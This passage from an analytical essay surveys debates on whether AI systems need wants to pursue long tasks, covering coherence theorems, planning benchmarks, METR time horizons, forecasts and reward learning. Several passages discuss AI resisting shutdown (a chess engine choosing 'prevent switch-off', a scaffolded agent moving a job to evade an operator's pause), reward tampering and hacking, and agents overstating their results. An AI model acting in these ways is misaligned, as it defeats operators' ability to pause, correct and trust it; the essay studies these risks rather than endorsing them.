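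Another participant defended Soares, saying that Christiano had changed the question. The participant argued that a person can work out how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, but does so because they want something else, perhaps to win an argument. Similarly, an AI that could answer hard enough questions would probably have goals of some kind, and its main goal was unlikely to be answering questions. This may be true, but it assumes that machines need a motive to think, as people do, which is the point in dispute.

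Christiano pressed Soares to name a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. He suspected that Soares would name something like going to the moon, and would still be making the same argument after AI had made research ten times faster. He didn't think foreshadowing in a novel required wanting, since an author can decide what will happen, write it down and then plant the hints. A defender of Soares's view offered a test that Soares had suggested elsewhere, which is to train a model only on text from before 1990 and see whether it can come up with later ideas about what a superintelligent machine should do. Success would be impressive, but the test seems to measure originality more than wanting.

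### The overturned chessboard

Chess engines plan far ahead, and Soares counts them as wanting checkmate in a limited way, because they reach it however the opponent plays. One critic objected that an engine does nothing when someone overturns the board, swaps the pieces or refuses to make its moves. If the engine still counts as wanting checkmate, the critic argued, then we can't infer from a machine's wanting something how it will behave in the world. Otherwise, a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

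That would change if the engine's search included events off the board. Suppose that programmers added a position called "switched off", which counts as not winning, and a move called "prevent switch-off". If the engine had a 90% chance of winning when left alone, but a 30% chance of being switched off first, its overall chance of winning would be 63%. Preventing switch-off would raise that chance back to 90%, provided the move didn't weaken the engine's position on the board. The engine would therefore choose the move even if it had no desire to survive.

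In the debate under *Chess bots do not have goals*, one participant said the worry was that a superintelligent AI would be as relentless in the real world as the engine Stockfish is among valid chess moves. The other replied that developers train all AI in domains narrower than the real world. That reply is less reassuring for a language model than for Stockfish, because the text a language model learns from contains many descriptions of off switches and people using them. A language model can represent its own shutdown, but it would behave like the altered engine only if it also treated shutdown as a loss.

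### Whether the model wants something or the whole system does

A proposal from the same discussion is to draw a box around a system and look only at its inputs and outputs. On this view, Soares and Christiano could both be partly right. If the box contains only a language model, it takes in text and produces text, and may work as readily towards one goal as another. If the box also contains the scaffold, which repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out, the whole system may steer towards a single outcome for days. The model could still be a tool within that system, just as a calculator is still a tool inside a guided missile.

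On this view, Codex with a standing goal wants something in the behavioural sense until the user clears the goal, although the model inside it may want nothing.

The whole system could still be dangerous. If a scaffold repeatedly prompts a model for ways to finish a job despite the latest obstacles, one of those obstacles could be an operator who is about to pause the job. A model that simply answered well might suggest moving the job to another computer, and the scaffold would do so. Whether this happened would depend on how the model interpreted the request and whether its training kept it from working around its operators. The operators could at least read the goal in the prompt and change it, which they couldn't do if it were encoded in the model's parameters.

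The participant who proposed the boxes expected the danger to grow as people gave such systems harder problems. A system that has to ask permission at every obstacle is slow, so developers would keep giving it more freedom to handle them itself. They could end up with a dangerous system without ever training a model that had goals about the world.

Others compared the combined system to a company, which can pursue a ten-year strategy even if few of its employees care about it. A critic pointed out that the employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses. The reply was that these wants can all be short-term, which makes them less dangerous.

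Developers might be able to train models deliberately to have short-term wants. They could have a person rate each hour of a model's work on a six-month project by how useful it looked, instead of rewarding the model for the project's result. The model would learn to do work that raters approve of, and would have less reason to care about how the project turned out. But six months of ordinary working weeks would require about a thousand ratings. The model might also do worse, because an hour's work can look unpromising and still be the right thing to do.

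In a review below Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks this idea is sound in principle but doubts that it is practical. He also points out that a machine could want both to finish a task and to act with integrity, and that the desire for integrity could outweigh the other when they conflict, as it often does in people. Soares doesn't discuss this possibility, which would mean that a persistent machine need not resist shutdown.

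Byrnes still thinks Soares has noticed an important incentive. Language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, which relieves people who worry about AI but disappoints investors, who pay companies to change it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, makes a similar point about AI becoming able to complete longer tasks, which call for more initiative.

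### What the coherence theorems prove

Long before language models could do such tasks, people argued on mathematical grounds that advanced AI would pursue goals. Suppose an agent prefers cherries to apples, bananas to cherries, and apples to bananas, and will pay a cent for each improvement. Someone can trade it a cherry for its apple, then a banana for the cherry, then an apple for the banana, charging a cent each time. The agent ends up with an apple again and three cents less. Advanced agents would presumably avoid such losses, so their preferences should be consistent, or "coherent". Many writers concluded that such agents would act to maximise some quantity, and would seek resources and resist shutdown to do so.

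They often cited a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it makes four assumptions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
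- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if we can give each outcome *x* a number *u*(*x*), called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery *L* with the higher expected utility:

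EU(*L*) = Σ *p*ᵢ *u*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *x*ᵢ. If three outcomes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the agent will prefer a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst to the middle one, because the gamble has an expected utility of 7. If the chances are 50-50, the gamble's expected utility is 5, so the agent will choose the middle outcome.

The theorem does not limit which outcomes get high numbers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based an objection on this in his essay *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains it, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that exact history above all others. For example, a machine that spins on the spot all day maximises a utility function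 that gives 1 to a day of spinning and 0 to everything else. So if we know only that a machine maximises some utility function, we can't conclude that it pursues goals in any worrying sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning as technically sound but argues that Shah missed a connection between coherence and goals.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence can still push agents towards pursuing goals, even if it doesn't guarantee that they will. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes, since it does worse by its own standards when its preferences conflict. The spinning machine doesn't care about outcomes, so coherence doesn't push it towards goals.

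Other critics pointed out that Shah's trick works best on past behaviour. If we also know what a system *would* do in other circumstances, calling it a maximiser can be informative. Shah accepted this, but said that coherence alone still didn't imply danger. The critics' point does help Soares, who defines wanting by what a machine would do if things went differently. If someone holds the spinning machine still and it makes no effort to get free, it doesn't want to spin in his sense.

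A more recent reply to Shah is that reinforcement learning that grades outcomes will penalise an agent for going round in circles, so it should produce agents that rank outcomes consistently. This seems right, but the conclusion then depends on how developers train AI, not on the theorem. Shah now thinks goal-directed AI is more likely than he used to, because he sees a greater chance that reinforcement learning with large neural networks will produce very capable systems.

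### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed an earlier step of the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI had often cited theorems as proof that an agent will lose out unless it maximises expected utility. Thornley went through these theorems and found that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't mention losses. He traced the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which had overlooked Completeness.

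Completeness requires more than being able to choose between any two options. It allows indifference but rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot we add a dollar to. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. No utilities can describe this person's preferences, because if the album were worth as much as the egg, it would be worth less than the egg plus a dollar.

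An agent with such a gap could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. It can avoid being exploited this way by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this rule, once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley shows that the rule always works in this way if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

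An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without maximising expected utility. This could matter for correction, because an agent that doesn't rank carrying on against shutting down might see no reason to give up even something small to carry on.

Some readers objected to Thornley's title because the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. One challenged him to describe a powerful system that steers the future, doesn't maximise expected utility and doesn't lose out. An example would help, but the theorems were supposed to establish what such systems must be like before anyone had built one. *Let's look for coherence theorems* later stated the claim more precisely and proved that it is false in general.

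These objections weaken Soares's argument less than the older one, because his is based on obstacles rather than bets. A machine with a few gaps in its preferences could still pursue the outcomes it does care about very persistently.

### A prediction about novels

One commenter on Soares's post tried to settle the question with a forecast. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025, AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who didn't know which novel was which, or language models that usually agreed with such people. If AI reached that standard, the commenter gave an 85% chance that it could do so while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The chance of both is about 60%.

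It is hard to say whether the first part of the forecast came true, because the nearest evidence isn't a blind comparison of whole novels. In *Can You Vibe-Code a Novel?* (2025), a writer who used to say that AI couldn't write a novel described producing one of more than 50,000 words, and changed the answer to "a meandering yes". *AIs can beat human fiction writers* reports that AI can apparently outdo professionals at flash fiction (very short stories), at least for undemanding readers. It attributes this mostly to the poor quality of the professionals' stories, and adds that novels take very different skills. In *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a critic's first impression was that the entries were not slop but not especially good, and that the same was true of much human fiction. The forecast was about an average bookshop novel, not a great one, so this evidence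 leaves the question open.

The second part is even harder to judge, because nobody agreed on what "tool-like" meant. Another participant objected that the meaning of the term was nearly the whole disagreement, and that defining it might take new scientific discoveries.

Coding agents are a better test than novels, since they now work for hours on tasks that were far beyond AI in 2023. Soares can fairly say that they want more, in his sense, than 2023 models did. But Christiano objected that the danger comes from wants that a user can't replace, and in ordinary use these agents still drop a goal when the user clears it.

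## Why planning is hard and how far machines now do it

Soares and Christiano disagreed about whether a machine has to want anything to carry out a long task, but both expected machines to become good at long tasks. For most of the history of AI, that was doubtful. Planning gets harder very quickly as tasks get longer. As late as 2024, most language models failed to rearrange a few toy blocks if someone renamed the moves.

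### Why good plans are hard to find

A machine with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans. A computer that checked a billion plans every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all, and adding one more step would raise that to more than 30,000 years.

Planning programs avoid much of this work by examining each situation only once, even when many plans lead to it. For example, five blocks can stand on a table in only 501 arrangements, if all that matters is which block is on top of which. But ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements. Some problems also have no short solution. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and twenty take more than a million.

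In 1994 the computer scientist Tom Bylander studied the difficulty of classical planning, in which the planner knows the starting situation completely, every action has fixed conditions and effects, and nothing else changes the world. He proved that even deciding whether a plan exists is "PSPACE-complete", which roughly means that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. With every known method that solves all such problems, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

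Bylander's result is about the hardest cases, and many practical problems have shortcuts. To rearrange blocks, for example, a planner can put them all on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up. This moves each block at most twice, though there may be a shorter plan.

Classical planning also requires someone to list what every action does. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that takes a package from Paris to London. The action "drive" changes the truck's city, and the planner treats everything else as unchanged. A real delivery also needs fuel, customs papers and a rested driver, and nobody could list everything that might matter. (In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the related "frame problem" of how to state in logic everything that an action leaves unchanged.)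 Language models have an advantage here because their training text covers things like customs papers, so they may bring them up without being told to, though they may also overlook them.

Hidden information makes planning harder still. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 30% chance that a bridge on the route is closed, which would add two hours to the trip. Setting off without checking adds an average delay of 36 minutes, while phoning ahead takes five. A planner designed for complete information would never include the call, because it moves neither the truck nor the package. Planning with incomplete information means considering every way the world might be. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 possibilities, and twenty allow more than a million.

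A machine that learns from rewards also has to work out which of its choices earned them. When a job takes 1,000 steps and is scored only at the end, that score is the only feedback on 1,000 choices, some of which were probably mistakes. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. The machine might also never find the reward. If success required one particular option out of ten at each of twenty steps, random attempts would succeed on average once in 10²⁰ tries.

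Developers can help by starting from human examples or scoring parts of the job along the way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because software can check the answers. This method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

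### How small errors add up

A machine can find a good plan and still fail to carry it out. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

LeCun has used this arithmetic since 2023 to argue that text prediction is the wrong basis for reasoning and planning. If each token that a language model produces has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the answer never gets back on course, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

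P = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

This shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun would rather build machines that plan using a learned model of the world.

The calculation is right, but the assumption that the answer never gets back on course is doing most of the work. If the machine catches and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the formula becomes

P = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, repairs make an enormous difference:

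| Steps | No errors repaired | 9 in 10 repaired | 99 in 100 repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Catching nine errors in ten lets a machine take on a task ten times as long with about the same chance of success. So a modest improvement in noticing mistakes can look like a sudden leap in the ability to do long tasks.

Recent models are strong evidence against LeCun's assumption. Corrêa and colleagues report that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced a correct plan with 1,729 steps. Without repairs, it would have needed to get each step right more than 99.7% of the time to have even a 1% chance of doing that. Developers train "reasoning models" like this one to write out long working before they answer. As it works, a model can try an approach, find a fault and start again, so an early bad token doesn't have to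 spoil the answer.

The formula is more accurate when nothing catches mistakes between one task and the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four similar questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. But on average, they answered all four questions in a family correctly four times each for only 85.8% of families.

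Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answered 93.8% of questions correctly on all four tries. If its failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, it would get through 0.938⁴ = 77% of families without a mistake. It got through 80.5%, so its errors compounded almost as LeCun's formula predicts.

The formula fits repeated tries at the *same* question less well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its mistakes had been random, it would have answered about 91% of questions correctly four times in a row, but it did so on 97.5%. It mostly failed the same few questions each time, so asking it to repeat its work wouldn't have caught those errors.

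More reasoning greatly reduced some kinds of error but barely reduced others. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its all-correct score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. This makes sense if reasoning works partly by repairing errors. A model can recheck a sum it has written down, but if it has miscounted the mugs in an image, its later reasoning starts from the wrong number. About three quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading images.

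These scores exaggerate how often models fail at simple things, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People correctly answered about 91% of the questions they tried. Still, errors will compound in the same way for an agent that has to read a hundred screens in a row.

*EarthRecord* (2026) found inconsistency in agents too. It gave each model three tries at 226 questions about changes in satellite images. Each of the six leading models got between 11 and 28 of the questions right on some tries and wrong on others. GPT-6 Luna, one of the smallest models, did this on 100.

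### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

Much of the doubt about whether language models could plan came from *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University. In its best-known problems, a model has to turn one arrangement of blocks into another by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them.

The team also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, with the same rules but unrelated words for the moves, such as "attack" and "feast". The change doesn't affect a planning program, which doesn't use the words' meanings. A person would find it annoying but could work through the problems with pencil and paper. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 solved none of the 600 disguised problems, and an improved version solved seven. GPT-4 later solved 26. The researchers concluded that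 the models had been matching patterns in familiar text about blocks.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that by September 2024 the best ordinary language model could solve 62.6% of the plain problems, but no such model had reached 5% on the disguised ones. They also gave GPT-4 a key for translating the strange words back into the usual ones, which should have made the two versions equally easy, but its score on the disguised problems rose to only 10%.

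The same paper recorded the first big change, which came with o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI had just released. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when the researchers replaced the words with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar pattern on a second kind of problem with more possible moves at each step, where o1-preview solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

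But o1-preview was still unreliable. It solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, and most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave it 100 unsolvable problems, whose goals were contradictory. It identified 27 as unsolvable and presented a full plan as the solution to 54. An ordinary planning program called Fast Downward solved all of the original 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost. o1-preview took at least 40 seconds per problem and cost $42 per hundred problems.

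| Model | Plain blocks | Disguised blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model in 2024 | 63% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested on this set | 97% |

The last row comes from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used a smaller sample and had another language model judge the answers. In the same test, GPT-5.4 solved only 33% of the disguised problems by itself. It solved all of them when it translated each problem into a formal language and passed the translation to an ordinary planning program. For practical purposes, an agent that can use such a program doesn't need to be good at this kind of planning itself.

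Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder comparison, with 360 new problems based on an international competition for planning programs. The largest had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps, while the original PlanBench problems had at most five blocks. A separate program checked every step of every plan.

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, since replaced by stronger models, solved 245. The best planning program, a winner of the 2023 competition, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced every name.

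Part of that last result may come from memory. In its working, Gemini often recognised a disguised puzzle from its structure alone, such as Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. But it never recognised four of the eight kinds of problem, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems with disguised names than with ordinary ones, which is hard to explain as pattern matching on familiar words.

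The model's advantage also varied by domain. It solved all 45 problems in one repetitive domain, where the planning program solved 30. But in another, which involves coordinating several exploration rovers, the model solved 16 and the program solved 31. The programs also use far less computing power and remain well ahead at finding the *shortest* plan.

These tests show that language models can plan when someone gives them the rules, the starting position and the goal. They measure skill, not whether a model is attached to a goal. They also leave out most of what makes real planning hard, because no information is hidden and every action has exactly the effects described.

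### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure how well agents do on more realistic work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

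P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and the paper estimates that it now doubles every 3.6 months.

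METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such a figure measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can be left to work alone, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals another problem.

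A 50% success rate isn't very reliable, either. If *b* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% chance of success on tasks of just under seven hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks.

Some of the failures behind these averages recur on the same tasks. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of a little over two hours. In six attempts at each task of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had been like a coin toss, all six results would have been the same on only about 3% of tasks. So an agent's horizon partly reflects which tasks it knows how to do, as well as how long it can go without making a mistake.

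The tasks are also unusually tidy, with complete instructions and results that software can score. METR likens the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and considerably worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it.

The longest tasks are also difficult to measure. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The trend could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks,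 because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. METR hasn't released the data needed to check this.

### From tests to real work

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

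*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. But the agents are still much better at monitoring training runs than at working on inference code.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used this kind of data to challenge METR's figures as a guide to ordinary work. He compared what OpenAI and Google report about their own use of AI with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. This suggests that a model that can do a day's work on a tidy task may be able to do much less than an hour of the work that people in these companies need, though it doesn't show that METR measured its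 own tasks wrongly.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models some of the work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Another Epoch experiment tested whether agents can come up with new ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best results achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. The paper's subtitle is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". If agents do tend to overstate their results, that is a serious weakness on long projects, which depend on catching errors.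 Errors are harder to catch in research than in programming, because an agent can run tests on its code but has no comparable test for whether an idea is disappointing.

This evidence suggests that machines can plan, and that they do it best where their mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct.

### Forecasts of autonomous AI

If METR's trend continued, with a doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach a year of full-time work around September 2028. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, a little over six doublings from 27 hours. At the pace METR originally found, with a doubling every seven months, it would take until the middle of 2030.

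The forecast date is not very sensitive to the starting point. If today's measured horizons were too long by a factor of 2.3, the date would slip by about four months. Even a 33-fold gap between tests and real work would add only a year and a half, provided the gap stayed the same size. But Naam finds that it is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations had predicted. If he is right, the trend in the tests is a poor guide to when machines will reach a given horizon in real work, even if METR measures that trend accurately.

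The AI Futures Project expects faster progress than this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

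They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up the work of improving AI, better AI will speed it up further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

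Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, and METR warns that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model, AI had less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. They treat this as a sign that things are moving faster than they thought, which may well be right. But it is also a reason to trust the model less, and they couldn't settle on an explanation of where it went wrong. After they filtered its scenarios to match METR's estimate, the model gave a median date of February 2027, while their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

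Forecasters have recently both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, points to 19 software tasks that would each take people more than eight hours, 14 of which an Anthropic model had already solved at least some of the time. It concluded that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Yet in November, the best public models still failed about half of the roughly 27-hour tasks in METR's newer and harder set.

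Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They could be right about this even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, because a company could have a superhuman researcher in its data centre for years before hospitals or courts worked any differently. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. The two forecasts conflict more directly over whether skill at checkable tasks will spread to open-ended ones. The experiments at METR and Epoch suggest that it hasn't spread very far yet.

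On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has scored every New Year since. He expected no AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and no robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He defined an ongoing existence as one in which no day simply repeats the one before, as each day did for AI systems at the time.

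Neither date had passed by his latest scorecard, in January 2026, and a prediction of this kind is wrong only if someone builds the machine before the predicted date. Agents that keep notes and wake themselves to check on a job already have a little of what he described. But a longer time horizon wouldn't show that an agent had reached the level of a mouse, which spends its day finding food and avoiding cats without anyone telling it to.

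## Why it is hard to build a machine that wants something

If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores that a chess program gives to positions, the same search will look for ways to lose as thoroughly as it looked for ways to win. As Christiano argued, a system can plan well for a goal without being attached to it. A mouse's interest in food must come from something other than its skill at getting it, and the same would be true of a machine's interest in anything.

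Researchers have tried to give machines interests of their own through rewards, training on many examples, curiosity, and built-in drives. How well they have done depends on which of three things they meant by "making a machine want something": giving it a goal that persists from one situation to the next, giving it the particular goal its makers had in mind, or building a machine that forms a goal of its own and keeps it.

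### Writing the goal as a reward

The simplest idea is to reward a machine for doing what people want and expect it to want the reward. In a common family of training methods, known as policy gradients, the network tries an action and the training procedure then changes its parameters by a rule like this:

θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here θ are the network's parameters, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network chooses action *a* in situation *s*. The part beginning with ∇ is the direction to move the parameters that makes this action more likely. R is the reward and α is a step size, so a bigger reward moves the parameters further in that direction.

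Suppose a robot is equally likely to pick up a piece of litter or walk past it. In the simplest network of this kind, with a step size of 1, a reward of 1 for picking it up raises the chance of doing so again from 50% to 73%, while a reward of 0 leaves it at 50%. The network never needs to receive the reward number. If the developers switch the reward off after training, the robot will keep picking up litter.

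In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alexander Turner argued that training generally won't produce a "reward optimizer", an agent that would choose reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, the brain's reward strengthens the thoughts that led there, which were mostly about friends, pizza and where the shop is. Similarly, rewarding a robot for collecting litter strengthens its routines for spotting and grabbing litter. If the robot later discovers that a person delivers its reward by pressing a button, it could press the button itself. But doing so would only make it more likely to press the button again, and its training has given it no reason to want that.

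In reply to the objection that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward, Turner argued that it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours agents that head for red objects. He also dismissed theorems that guarantee that a learner will find the most rewarding behaviour, because they assume it eventually tries everything. A learner may not do so, just as a person may never try, or become addicted to, a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world.

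This is a good argument against treating reward-seeking as part of the definition of reinforcement learning, but it is weaker as a forecast. The litter robot starts out with no idea of reward, whereas a language model has read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Training may then strengthen the thought "this will score well". Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He has since accepted the point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely, though he still doesn't expect it to emerge from ordinary training. When Anthropic's researchers tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward, it did so in well under 1% of trials.

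Even a machine that wanted reward would need the right reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a stand-in for the true reward "unhackable" if getting more of it can never mean getting less of what people want. Rewarding a robot for each piece of litter it puts in the bin fails this test, because the robot could tip the bin out and start again. They proved that if the machine can behave in any way, including at random, the only unhackable stand-ins are those that give the same reward for everything, which are useless, and those that rank every way of behaving exactly as the true reward does.

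### Letting training produce the goal

Training leaves a machine with some tendency, whether or not anyone has managed to specify it. In CoinRun, a simple video game, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right and was the only source of reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

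These agents kept their skill but used it for something nobody had asked for. The reward was correct, since agents received it only for getting coins. But in training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so the update rule could not distinguish between them, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The same thing happened in mazes. An agent was trained to reach a yellow line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

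It can be hard to say what goal such an agent has. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest scores to places beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, an agent that valued the wall should have stopped there, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor and critic had learned different goals, and neither goal was to reach the coin.

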